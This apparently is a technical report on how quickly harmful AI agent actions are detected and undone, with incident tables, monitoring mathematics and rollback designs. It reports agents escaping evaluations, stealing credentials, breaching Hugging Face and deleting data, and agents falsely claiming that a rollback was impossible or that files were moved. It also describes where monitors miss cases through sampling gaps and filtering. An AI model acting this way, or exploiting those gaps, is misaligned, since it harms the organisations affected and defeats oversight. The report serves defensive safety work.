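In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

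That result is reassuring, but the test was small. By the calculation used for drills, finding all four known incidents is compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. The test was also easier than a drill, because the people who designed the search already knew what the four incidents looked like.

The description of the harm also changed. In July, Anthropic wrote that in the most serious incident a model had taken credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. First accounts tend to appear while staff are still investigating, so they may well understate what was lost or how long the repair took.

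### Deletions that were over in seconds

In these incidents agents had days or months to do harm. Some of the best-known failures at companies that use agents for ordinary work happened much faster. The deletion of a production database mentioned earlier, at a company called PocketOS, took nine seconds. No alert could have stopped it in time, so the lasting damage depended on whether anyone could recover the data, which PocketOS did.

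In the 2025 Replit case, the agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he recovered his database. A user who believed the agent would have recorded a permanent loss. An agent's false statement can therefore delay rollback. Gemini CLI's false report that it had moved the files could have delayed detection in the same way.

The break-ins were much harder for the victims to see than these deletions, because the agents mostly copied data and left the systems running.

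### The incidents side by side

The table lists the stages of each incident. A dash marks a time or outcome that has not been established. Two incidents appear twice because two organizations noticed them at different times.

| Incident | Onset | First alert | Who noticed | Recognition | Containment | Rollback | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server, first compromise | 26 June 2026, 20:15 | 27 June | A monitoring tool, then staff repairing an outage | 5 July, 19:50 | 5 July, until tests resumed on 7 July | Server rebuilt by 6 July, 01:16 | None reported |
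| OpenAI's package server, second compromise | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool | 19 July, by 17:37 | Began 19 July, 17:37; last model version shut down 29 July | Completion not disclosed | Secrets read; no customer data affected |
| Hugging Face attack, as Hugging Face saw it | 11 July, 04:38 | During the attack | Its own monitoring | About 13 July | 13 July, by 14:14 | Affected machines rebuilt by 16 July | Private data and source code copied |
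| Hugging Face attack, as OpenAI saw it | 11 July, 04:38 | 19 July, 12:03, about other activity | OpenAI, with evidence from Hugging Face | 20 July | Already contained | By Hugging Face | As above |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 at the earliest | 23 July | Anthropic's search | 24 July | Runs already over | Under way on 30 July | Data and credentials copied, records deleted |
| The malicious package, as PyPI saw it | Between April and July 2026 | – | PyPI's security systems | Within an hour | Package removed within an hour; agent continued | – | One company's credentials copied |
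| Anthropic's fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Staff collecting transcripts | August | Run already over | – | – |
| PocketOS | 2026 | – | The company | – | Deletion over in nine seconds | Data recovered | – |
| Replit | 2025 | – | The user | – | Deletion already complete | By the user | Data recovered |
| Gemini CLI | 2025 | – | The user | – | Loss already complete | – | The moved files |

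The detection times range from under an hour to about seven months, so an average would not mean much. The table is more useful for showing when the delays occurred. In the first OpenAI compromise, nearly all of the delay came after the first alert, while in Anthropic's incidents it came before anyone had received an alert. Better monitoring would have addressed the delay in Anthropic's incidents but might have done little in the OpenAI case, where a tool had raised an alert and staff had already investigated it.

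The two OpenAI compromises are also evidence against relying on rollback alone. OpenAI rebuilt its server within hours of opening the incident, but agents had administrator access again a week later. The rebuild was a quick repair by the usual measures, because it restored the service and closed the known flaws. But the models returned to the same kind of task and had the same reason to look for a way out.

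### What collections of cases add

Ten rows are too few to show which kinds of incident are common. A larger collection, such as the 188 cases gathered by the data-security company Cyera, can reveal which kinds of failure recur and which ones a deployer hasn't thought of. It is a much weaker source for how long incidents last, because it includes only incidents that people have noticed and made public.

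Anthropic's discovery of its four incidents can be traced to Hugging Face's statement on 16 July, which helped OpenAI identify its own part in the attack. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search, and the January incident came to light when transcripts were collected for an outside review of that search's findings. If Hugging Face had noticed nothing, all four incidents might still be unknown. A collection of incidents that closed on 20 July 2026 would have included none of them, and one that closed at the end of the month would have included all but the oldest.

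Claims about which incident came first have the same weakness. The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote calls the Hugging Face attack the first publicly documented attack to run without any human direction. "Publicly" was a necessary qualifier, because it later emerged that one of Anthropic's models had broken into a real organization six months earlier.

Some kinds of failure are also more likely than others to become public. Suppose that companies have 100 incidents in which an agent deletes something important and staff notice within an hour, and 900 quiet failures that take weeks to find. If half of the deletions become public but only 2% of the quiet failures do, a collection of public incidents will contain 50 deletions and 18 quiet failures. Its median time to detection will be under an hour, although nine out of ten of all the incidents took weeks to find.

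The bias can also run the other way, making incidents seem to last longer than they usually do. A company has little reason to publish a deletion that staff reversed in five minutes, while a break-in that lasted for months gets attention because of its length. Without knowing which effect is stronger, nobody can correct a collection's average. Large AI developers are probably overrepresented as well, because they keep complete transcripts of their tests and can search millions of them, and journalists write about what they find. A small company whose agent has been sending customers wrong invoices may have no such records and get no press coverage.

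Anyone compiling these incidents also has to decide what counts as one case. The Hugging Face attack was a single event with two detection times. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs, four of them against the same organization, so counting runs instead of incidents would give that organization four times the weight.

Second-hand accounts can get dates wrong. Willison built his timeline from a conference talk that OpenAI gave three weeks before its report. He dates OpenAI's revocation of the agents' credentials to 4 July and its first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, while the report puts each a day later. A one-day error hardly matters for an incident that went unnoticed for seven months, but it would make a measurement of the hours between an alert and a shutdown useless. Those intervals have to come from first-hand records with clock times.

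The start of an incident is often less certain than its end. Anthropic dates its earliest cases only to the month. OpenAI can date the first message between agents to the minute, but someone compiling cases still has to decide whether the harm began with that message, with the internet access two weeks later or with the first stolen data. The time to the 19 July alert is 54 days when counted from the first file that agents wrote to Hugging Face in May, but 8 days when counted from the first leak in July.

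## What delays noticing

A deployer can locate a delay like those at OpenAI and Anthropic by splitting time to detection into five steps. A system records the action, the record reaches a monitor, the monitor scores it, an alert reaches a person, and that person judges whether the action was harmful. The shop's 45 minutes might have divided up like this:

| Step | Time taken | Reason |
|---|---|---|
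| Record the action | Under a second | The database writes a log entry |
| Get the record to the monitor | 5 minutes | The shop forwards its logs in batches |
| Score it | 7 minutes | The monitor waits until it has seen enough odd changes |
| Get the alert to a person | 31 minutes | The alert sits in a shared inbox |
| Judge it | 2 minutes | An employee compares a few records |

For 36 of the 45 minutes, the information was waiting for something or someone to look at it. A better monitor would have shortened only the third step. If a step fails completely, detection depends on luck, such as a customer complaining or a server going down.

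### What the records contain

Companies monitor their agents with observability tools, which collect records from running programs so that engineers can reconstruct what happened. The basic record is a span, which covers one operation and has a start time, an end time and a set of labels. A trace links all the spans from one task. When the shop's agent corrects an address, the trace has a span for the whole task and, inside it, a span for each model call and each tool call.

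Many of these tools use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the format of such data. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the labels for details such as the agent's name and identifier, the model, the amount of text the model read and wrote, the tool, and the type of any error. Recording the messages, tool inputs and tool results is optional because they can be very long and may contain personal data.

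If the shop records only the basic labels, its 1,000 wrong changes would appear as 1,000 short spans with the same tool name and no errors. No monitor could find the mistake from these spans because they don't contain the addresses. If the shop also records the optional fields, a monitor can compare each new address with its source. Even then, the trace may not contain the old address, which staff need to undo the change.

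Programs normally send a span when the operation ends, so a three-hour command may not show up until it finishes. Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. One method picks tasks at random as they start, so keeping 1% of tasks throws away about 99% of the harmful ones. Another waits until tasks finish and keeps those that failed or ran slowly. This is sensible for finding crashes, but the shop would lose nearly all of the wrong address changes because they were quick and successful.

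Staff also have to connect each action to an agent and the permission it used. Making that connection was hard for the package server that OpenAI's agents attacked, because OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same credential, and a log entry under that credential could have come from any of them. If the shop gives each agent its own account and copies the trace's identifier into the database's audit log, an employee can go straight from a wrong record to the agent, task and tool call that produced it.

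### Records that nobody reads

In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic described how it monitored its own use of Claude. It kept every trajectory (the ordered record of an agent's steps in one task) from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and most trajectories from evaluations. But its main monitoring system covered neither reinforcement learning nor most evaluations. The three break-ins that Anthropic found in July all happened during evaluations, and the records of them were available to check.

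Even where the system did apply, the monitor that read both a model's input and its output saw only a sample:

| Anthropic's internal traffic, April 2026 | Share read |
|---|---|
| Calls that take an action, from the most common agent software | 25% |
| Other calls through the programming interface with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All traffic, in addition | 0.02% |

It also read everything flagged by a second monitor, which examined outputs alone.

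Sampling 25% of model calls can reveal more than 25% of harmful actions, because each call normally includes the history of the task so far, so a monitor that reads a later call can see an earlier action. If Anthropic picks calls at random and nine more calls follow a harmful action, the monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of the ten. If the harmful action comes at the very end, the chance is 25%. At a 0.2% sampling rate, even 100 calls give only an 18% chance. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's next report, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

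The blog also describes an agent that no monitor covered. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave the agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check this against.

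A monitor can also stop working without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting disabled both Anthropic's blocking of dangerous biology requests for contractors who were rating its models and the log of what the filter would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges went through during that period. Anyone checking the log would have seen no flags, just as if every request had been safe. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, and ai.rud.is reports that it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

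That case involved possible misuse of a model by people, rather than harm done by an agent, but an agent monitor can fail in the same way. A deployer can limit such a failure with little effort by running one seeded drill a day and having a separate program raise the alarm if no flag arrives. The failure would then last about a day instead of eleven months.

Outsiders need to know which records a search covered before they can judge its result. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and types of evaluation its first search of 141,006 runs included. The discovery of a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed suggests the question was reasonable.

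### How long periodic review takes

Some deployers review their agents' work at intervals, say once a day. The expected delay in noticing a harmful action then depends on the time between reviews, T, and on recall, r, the share of harmful cases that a review catches.

Harm can begin at any moment between two reviews, so the next one is T/2 away on average. If each review has an independent chance r of catching the harm, it takes 1/r reviews on average to catch it, just as it takes six throws of a die on average to get a six. The first review comes after T/2, and each of the others adds T:

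expected delay = T/2 + T(1/r − 1) = T(1/r − 1/2)

For a daily review with 60% recall, this is 24 × (1.67 − 0.5), or 28 hours.

| Time between reviews | 30% recall | 60% recall | 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| One day | 68 hours | 28 hours | 15 hours |
| One hour | 2 hours 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 37 minutes |

Reviewing more often usually helps more than reviewing better. A perfect daily review would take 12 hours on average to catch a harmful action, while an hourly review that misses 40% of cases each time would take 70 minutes.

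The formula applies to lasting harm, such as a wrong address that stays in the database until someone corrects it. If each review covers only the previous day's log, reviewers have one chance to notice a single bad action. At 60% recall, they would never notice 40% of such actions.

The assumption that each review misses cases independently is much harder to defend. Two monitors can have the same 60% recall but very different delays. If one misses cases at random, it will have caught 99% of them after five daily reviews. If the other always misses the same kinds of case, it will still have caught only 60% after a year, so its expected delay has no limit. An ordinary recall test gives both the same score. To tell them apart, the deployer has to run each monitor several times on the same harmful cases and see whether the misses change.

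Most automatic reviews are probably closer to the second monitor, because a model that rereads the same log entry with the same instructions will often reach the same conclusion. The hourly row in the table is therefore optimistic for a deployer that runs one monitor 24 times a day.

Large cloud services have had a version of this problem. In 2017 Peng Huang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, described "gray failure", in which a system's own health checks find nothing wrong while the programs that depend on it are failing. A server might pass every check that it is running and still lose some of the data it handles. Running that check more often doesn't help. The researchers suggested, among other things, checking the system from the point of view of the programs that use it. The shop could do the equivalent by counting parcels that come back undelivered, which would reveal wrong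 addresses that a monitor had read and accepted.

### The work that false alerts create

A deployer can raise recall by making its monitor more sensitive, but then more harmless sessions set it off. If a company's agents handle 100,000 sessions a day and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 1%, it gets about 1,000 false alerts a day. Reading them at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

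Suppose that 10 of the sessions are harmful and the monitor flags nine of them. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would almost always be right. Reviewers can also get used to dismissing alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which left the tasks in use too long. The company is tightening its rules for dismissing warnings.

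If the company's staff could read only 200 alerts a day, the backlog would grow by about 800 daily. After one week, a new alert would wait 28 days to be read. Even if the monitor flagged the session within seconds, time to detection would still be a month. Reading the newest alerts first would shorten the wait for some, but most would never be read.

A 1% rate is realistic. In April, Anthropic's monitors flagged between 0.3% and 1.2% of internal traffic, depending on the monitor and its version. A second stage reduces the load. For the monitor that reads inputs and outputs, this stage drops 95% of the flags, then summarizes the rest and picks out the most worrying. Researchers read about 50 trajectories a week from the whole system. The same 95% cut would leave the company in the example with about 50 alerts a day, which one person could almost manage.

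The second stage can also lose real cases. Twice, a Claude model accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was because the second stage concentrates on behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. That priority is defensible for a company worried about catastrophes, but a deployer mostly worried about deleted data would need a different filter. If it copied Anthropic's, it would consistently miss cases like these, and repeated reviews wouldn't fix that.

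Recall should be measured across the whole chain, from the monitor to the people who review its alerts. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and a filter passes on 80% of those, reviewers see only 72% of harmful sessions, and they may misjudge some of them. Anthropic ran a small test of its second stage by adding five known bad trajectories to a day's traffic, and the stage passed on four. Anthropic had not tested some of its other filters, which it changes regularly.

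### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can cut false alarms without a filter by waiting for evidence to build up, but this makes detection slower. The standard tool for this is the cumulative-sum detector, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 to check the quality of factory output.

Suppose the shop counts undelivered parcels every hour and converts each count into a score, the number of standard deviations above the normal level. The detector keeps a running total. Each hour it adds the score minus 0.5, and it goes back to zero if the total would be negative:

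new total = max(0, old total + score − 0.5)

The method subtracts 0.5 from each hour's score, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed level, here 5. Scores average zero in normal hours, so the subtraction keeps pulling the total down. If the scores rise to 1.2, 0.3, 1.8, 0.9, 1.6, 2.1 and 1.0, the total goes to 0.7, 0.5, 1.8, 2.2, 3.3, 4.9 and 5.4, and the alarm sounds in the seventh hour, even though no single hour looks alarming by itself.

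Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. The table's figures hold if hourly scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and if the fault raises their average by one standard deviation.

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the fault begins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 days | 6.4 hours |
| 4 | 14 days | 8.3 hours |
| 5 | 39 days | 10.3 hours |
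| 6 | 107 days | 12.3 hours |

Raising a detector's level by one adds about two hours of delay and makes false alarms almost three times rarer. This tradeoff is worthwhile for a deployer with many agents. With 500 agents, each with its own detector set at 5, staff would get about 13 false alarms a day. Setting the detectors at 8 would reduce that to fewer than one a day and add six hours of delay.

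A simpler rule would sound the alarm whenever a single hour's score passed a set limit. To have a false alarm only every 39 days, the shop would have to set that limit at about 3.1 standard deviations. The rule would then take 52 hours on average to detect the same fault, five times as long as the cumulative sum. The simpler rule is quicker for big jumps. If the fault raised the scores by four standard deviations, the simpler rule would detect it in a little over an hour, and the cumulative sum in about two. The shop could run both to detect small and large jumps quickly.

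Unusual behaviour has to be judged against what is normal for that particular agent. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns that general thresholds produce either false alarms or misses because agents do such different work. It suggests tracking, for example, the volume of outgoing email for a customer-support agent and the commands that a coding agent runs. It also recommends Amazon software that learns each agent's normal range and adjusts it as the agent's behaviour varies. These adjustments reduce false alarms, but if harm grows slowly enough, the normal range can come to include it.

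Accumulating evidence also requires storing it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because it has caught several attacks only by looking across many requests. Customers who chose Anthropic expecting it to store nothing may object.

A cumulative sum is useful only for steady harm, and only if the deployer is counting something that the harm changes.

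### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

Before July, OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that these monitors covered "a significant majority" of the company's use of coding agents and many of its largest training runs. OpenAI had put them where it thought the risk was highest, but they did not run on the evaluations from which the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face.

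OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token (piece of text) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI now requires this system for training and evaluation runs that use tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. For the newer Astra models, the system covers all internal use with tools, and OpenAI has since extended it to customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

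OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second target addresses what went wrong on 27 June, when staff looked into an alert and let the run continue. Someone now has to show that an alert is false to keep the agent running, whereas before someone had to decide that the alert was serious enough to stop the agent. By this report's definitions, the agent may be contained before anyone has recognized harm.

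The first target is weaker than it looks because the clock starts when the monitoring system flags the activity, not when the activity begins. Nothing flagged the agents' second takeover of the package server for six days, so OpenAI could have met both targets and still responded at least six days after it began. A target for the time from onset to detection would be harder to meet, and OpenAI could check it only through drills or by working out the onset afterwards.

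OpenAI also says the new system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems." The first leak from Hugging Face was at 04:38 on 11 July, so the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. That is a useful lead, but the agents had been on the internet since 00:06 on 8 July, so OpenAI's claim would still hold even if the monitor had taken 52 hours to flag them.

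There are two other reasons for caution. First, when OpenAI's researchers went back through old runs, they used what they had learned from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall for the types of behaviour in the attack. If the current system includes those improvements, it is being judged on a case it has already learned from and could perform much worse on a new kind of failure. Second, paging someone helps only if it leads to a decision. One team discovered the message board in late May, but that didn't prevent the break-in.

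OpenAI is now writing down which behaviours staff must escalate, who has to respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. It is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically if the people paged don't answer quickly. These measures seem at least as important as the new detectors, because a monitor that flags an agent at 03:00 on a Sunday helps little if the 30 minutes start only when someone wakes up.

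Anthropic has gone further towards automating the first response. During its internal cybersecurity evaluations, a classifier checks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. For the cases it recognizes, time to detection is close to zero and the harm doesn't happen. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it.

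Outside those settings, Anthropic relies mostly on reviewing records afterwards. It has extended this review to most other internal use of agents based on its leading models. It also asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. The announcement sets no time limits like OpenAI's. A harmful action by an employee's coding agent might therefore go unnoticed until the next review, and the expected delay would depend on how often reviews happen and how much they catch.

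Ending a task automatically is easy to justify in a test, where a false alarm only wastes some computing. False alarms do more harm when agents are serving customers. At a 1% false-positive rate, the company with 100,000 sessions a day would cut off 1,000 harmless ones. AWS handles this by isolating an agent automatically only above a set level of severity, and by letting staff restore it by hand, preferably with more than one person's approval. It advises revoking the agent's credentials as well as stopping the program, since otherwise the agent can start again with the same permissions. It also recommends saving the agent's memory and pending operations first, because investigators will need them to work out what the agent did.

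## Which agent actions can be undone, and how fast

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. How much of it staff can undo, and how long that takes, depends on the kind of action and on what somebody saved beforehand.

### Three classes of action

| Class | Examples | What a repair can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable | An edited file, a changed record whose old value is in a log | The earlier state, exactly |
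| Compensable | A wrong charge, a hotel booking | An offsetting action such as a refund, often with some cost left over |
| Irrecoverable | A message someone has read, leaked customer data | Damage control, such as a correction or new passwords |

*Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a design for agents that work through ordinary apps. The design sorts actions in much the same way. Before a rollback, it shows the user which effects will remain, so that they don't mistake a partial undo for a complete one.

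*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever makes the repair already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Suppose a shop's agent cuts the price of a lamp from $80 to $8. The log has the old price and any manager can re-enter it, so the change is exactly reversible until a customer orders a lamp for $8. After that, the shop has to honour the sale or cancel it and apologize. An action can therefore move into a less reversible class before anyone notices it.

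Restoring the exact earlier state also takes preparation. Each tool in *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore has one part that saves whatever an undo would need, one that performs the action, and one that reverses it.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They classed 333 as having nothing to undo, such as tools that only read data. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders, and only 31 in the class for tools whose effects can be reversed exactly. These labels are drafts and don't account for how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample using suggestions from an AI model, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe.

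With that much disagreement, a deployer should test an undo before relying on its label. Waghmare and Sufi tried the documented way to reverse a commit in Git, a system for tracking versions of files. When the commit had completed a merge of two versions, the undo did not restore the unfinished merge.

### Snapshots and logs

A snapshot is a copy of data at one moment. Databases can return to moments between snapshots by combining them with a transaction log, a running record of every change. If the shop takes a full copy at 02:00 and wants its database as it was at 10:59, a point-in-time restore works like this:

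1. The software loads the 02:00 copy.
2. It replays the logged changes in order.
3. It stops at the last change before 10:59.
4. Staff check the result and switch users over to it.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested how well backups undo 22 scripted mistakes, such as deleting a table, on four kinds of database. Each vendor's minimum documented backup setup recovered every protected row the mistakes had destroyed. But on two of the four databases, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes survived the restore, and a deployer that checks only its data could miss it.

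In the same study, small AI models worked on databases with only their default settings. Permanent loss of protected rows ranged from none in 432 trials on Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes a table, to 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure is probably too high, because the test setup had purged a log that a real server would normally keep. The researchers attempted recovery within seconds of each mistake, or ten minutes later in some of the scripted tests, so the results don't show what happens when nobody notices for a day.

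*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an undo log for databases and snapshots for the agent's own files and programs. When the agent asks to change a database, the system saves the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched, all in a single transaction. To roll back, it works through these changes from newest to oldest, putting back the saved rows and deleting any the agent added. It then restores the files and programs from a snapshot. The system refuses any request it can't reverse.

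This protection slowed tasks by only 1% to 3%, including 3% on 50 database tasks. But the only remote service operations Planarian handles are database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If the shop's agent changed an address and an employee then corrected the customer's phone number, restoring the saved row would erase the correction.

Coding agents have a simpler version of the same protection. OPENDEV, the agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), takes a snapshot at every step that changes files, and its user can undo the changes with one command. This approach works well for files because one person usually controls them.

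A restore can also return the agent itself to an earlier point. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) warns that a restored agent can repeat external actions it has already taken, including payments.

### Sagas

Some tasks involve several companies' systems, and no single snapshot covers them all. A saga, which the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987, breaks such a task into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply the idea to teams of agents and use a trip to Germany as an example:

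| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book the flight to Berlin | Cancel it and pay any fee |
| 2 | Book the Berlin hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| 3 | Book the train to Cologne | Cancel under the railway's policy |
| 4 | Book the Cologne hotel | Cancel under the hotel's policy |
| 5 | Book the flight home | Cancel it and pay any fee |

If step 4 fails because the hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. It cancels in reverse order because later bookings depend on earlier ones. The agents can then plan again with most of the traveller's money refunded.

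A saga can start its repairs immediately when a booking fails, but it may start them too late when someone has to notice a mistake first. For example, a hotel might refund everything until the day before arrival and nothing afterwards, so a cancellation could recover all of the money or none of it, depending on when it is made. Other people can also see and act on a saga's early steps before the later ones finish.

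Chang and Geng's experiments tested planning, not cancellations. They gave four language models problems such as getting friends to a wedding on time, then changed the circumstances partway through. After a 1 p.m. traffic alert, DeepSeek R1 scheduled a drive to the airport for someone who had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of what has happened can't reliably reverse it, so SagaLLM's permanent record of completed steps is a sensible precaution. But the paper reports individual schedules rather than success rates, the models date from early 2025, and the experiments didn't involve reversing real bookings.

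Some systems leave compensating actions to an AI model. *POLAR* (2026) notes that SagaLLM has a language model write them when it plans the task. STRATUS, another research system, keeps a list of the actions its agents have taken and has a separate agent for undoing them. In either case, the model's mistakes could end up in the repair, so it makes sense for deployers to write and test their own compensations for common actions such as refunds.

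### Holding effects back

A deployer can make an email recallable by not sending it yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, apply this idea to a whole task:

1. The agent works on a private copy of the files it wants to change.
2. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox.
3. When the agent finishes, the system checks the whole task, including where the information in each message came from.
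4. If the task passes, the system applies the changes and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent might leak a password by reading a log that contains it, summarizing the log, and sending the summary to colleagues, though each step looks normal. In 45 risky tasks, Cordon stopped every violation before it took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Discarding the agent's local changes, which are held in a private copy, took a median of about 4 milliseconds. That figure doesn't apply to anything that has left the outbox.

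The hold has to last longer than the time to detection. In the earlier example, where the ten detection times ranged from 0.1 to 200 hours, a 90-minute hold would have left time to cancel the first harmful message in four incidents, and a ten-hour hold in eight. But a delivery reminder that arrives ten hours late may be useless, and an agent that needs a reply can't continue until its message goes out. Holding therefore suits invoices and bulk mailings better than live conversations.

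Delaying an action works especially well for deletions, because a deployer rarely needs data to disappear at once. Kaya and colleagues report that after an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company's hosting provider changed its software to delay deletions.

### What sets the speed of a rollback

The amount of data affects recovery time most when staff have to copy all of it. If the shop's database holds 500 GB and its backup system copies 200 GB an hour, a full restore takes two and a half hours, even if the agent changed only one record.

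Some storage systems avoid most of this copying by saving the old version of a block of data only when the block changes. A rollback then switches back to the old blocks. In Guo and colleagues' tests, rolling back 8 GB of files this way was 67 times as fast as restoring a full copy. Rolling back 8 GB of a running program's memory with Planarian was only four times as fast, because Planarian still had to rebuild the program.

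Before staff can undo the errors, they have to find the last good state of the data. Suppose the shop has 30 daily backups and staff don't know when the errors began. They can restore a backup from the middle of the month, check it, and then search the earlier or later half the same way. This takes up to five restores, or 12.5 hours of copying. With a log that shows the agent's first wrong change, they could find the last good state in minutes.

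The latest checkpoint is often the wrong one to restore. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a typical run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the gap between the error and a visible symptom lasted 67% of the run. A checkpoint from just before the symptom would therefore still contain the error. Restoring the agents to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. These numbers are only a rough guide, because an AI model made the judgments and most of the tasks involved answering questions rather than changing live systems.

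Undoing an action takes more work when other systems depend on the data it changed. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* gives the example of an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. Forecasting software then recalculates the quarter's sales, and another program moves staff to other projects. Correcting the original entry does not fix the forecast or the staffing plan. The example is hypothetical and HYCU sells backup software, but many companies connect their systems in this way.

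Researchers have tried to trace such effects automatically. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method for an agent's own memory and reasoning. The method maps everything that depended on a faulty record, keeps what other evidence supports, and repeats only the rest. However, the map may be incomplete. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) suggests rechecking more of the work when the effects are uncertain, and measuring how much valid work the repair preserves. The extra rechecking is safer but slower, and a deployer in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

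The last delay is waiting for someone with the authority to act. In February 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff held another snapshot, and the data was restored a day later. PocketOS also had to rely on its provider, because its backups were on the same volume that the agent deleted. Kaya and colleagues point out that in these cases, as in the Replit deletion, the data survived in a layer the agent couldn't reach. Such a layer is worth having, but deployers should find out beforehand who can access it and how quickly they respond.

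Inside a company, a full restore should probably need a second person's approval because it can erase other people's work. Reversing an agent's logged changes is less dangerous, so the employee on call could have standing permission to do it.

### An example with 4,000 customer records

Between 09:00 and 15:00, the agent puts wrong addresses into 4,000 of the shop's 20,000 customer records. During those six hours, staff edit 1,500 records, including 300 that the agent also changes. At 15:00 someone notices and stops the agent.

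A full restore to 09:00 reverses all 4,000 wrong changes. It also erases 1,500 staff edits and every order placed since then, and the shop has to close for two and a half hours during the restore. If each edit takes three minutes to re-enter, redoing them takes 75 hours of staff time, or seven and a half hours for ten people, provided they still know what the edits were.

Selective repair reverses only what the agent did:

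1. A program lists every change made under the agent's account, with the address before and after.
2. It compares the address the agent wrote with the one in the record now.
3. If they match, it puts back the address that was there just before the agent's change and leaves the other fields alone.
4. If they differ, someone has changed the address since, so the program sends the record to an employee.
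5. Staff check a sample of the results, then look for parcels and invoices that used a wrong address.

Suppose that in 240 of the 300 shared records, staff edited something other than the address, such as a phone number. The program can restore those addresses without touching the staff edits. In the other 60, staff edited the address. If half of those edits came before the agent's change, the program can restore the employee's version from the log. A person would have to check the remaining 30 records, which would take an hour and a half.

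| | Full restore | Selective repair |
|---|---|---|
| Staff edits erased | 1,500 | None |
| Time the shop is closed | 2.5 hours | None |
| Time to prepare and test | Little, if staff have practised | About 2 hours |
| Staff time to re-enter or check records | 75 hours | 1.5 hours |
| What it requires | A good backup | A log with the old value of every change |

Selective repair takes about 2 hours 45 minutes with two people checking the 30 records, plus the time to search for parcels and invoices. The full restore takes 10 hours with ten people and requires the same search.

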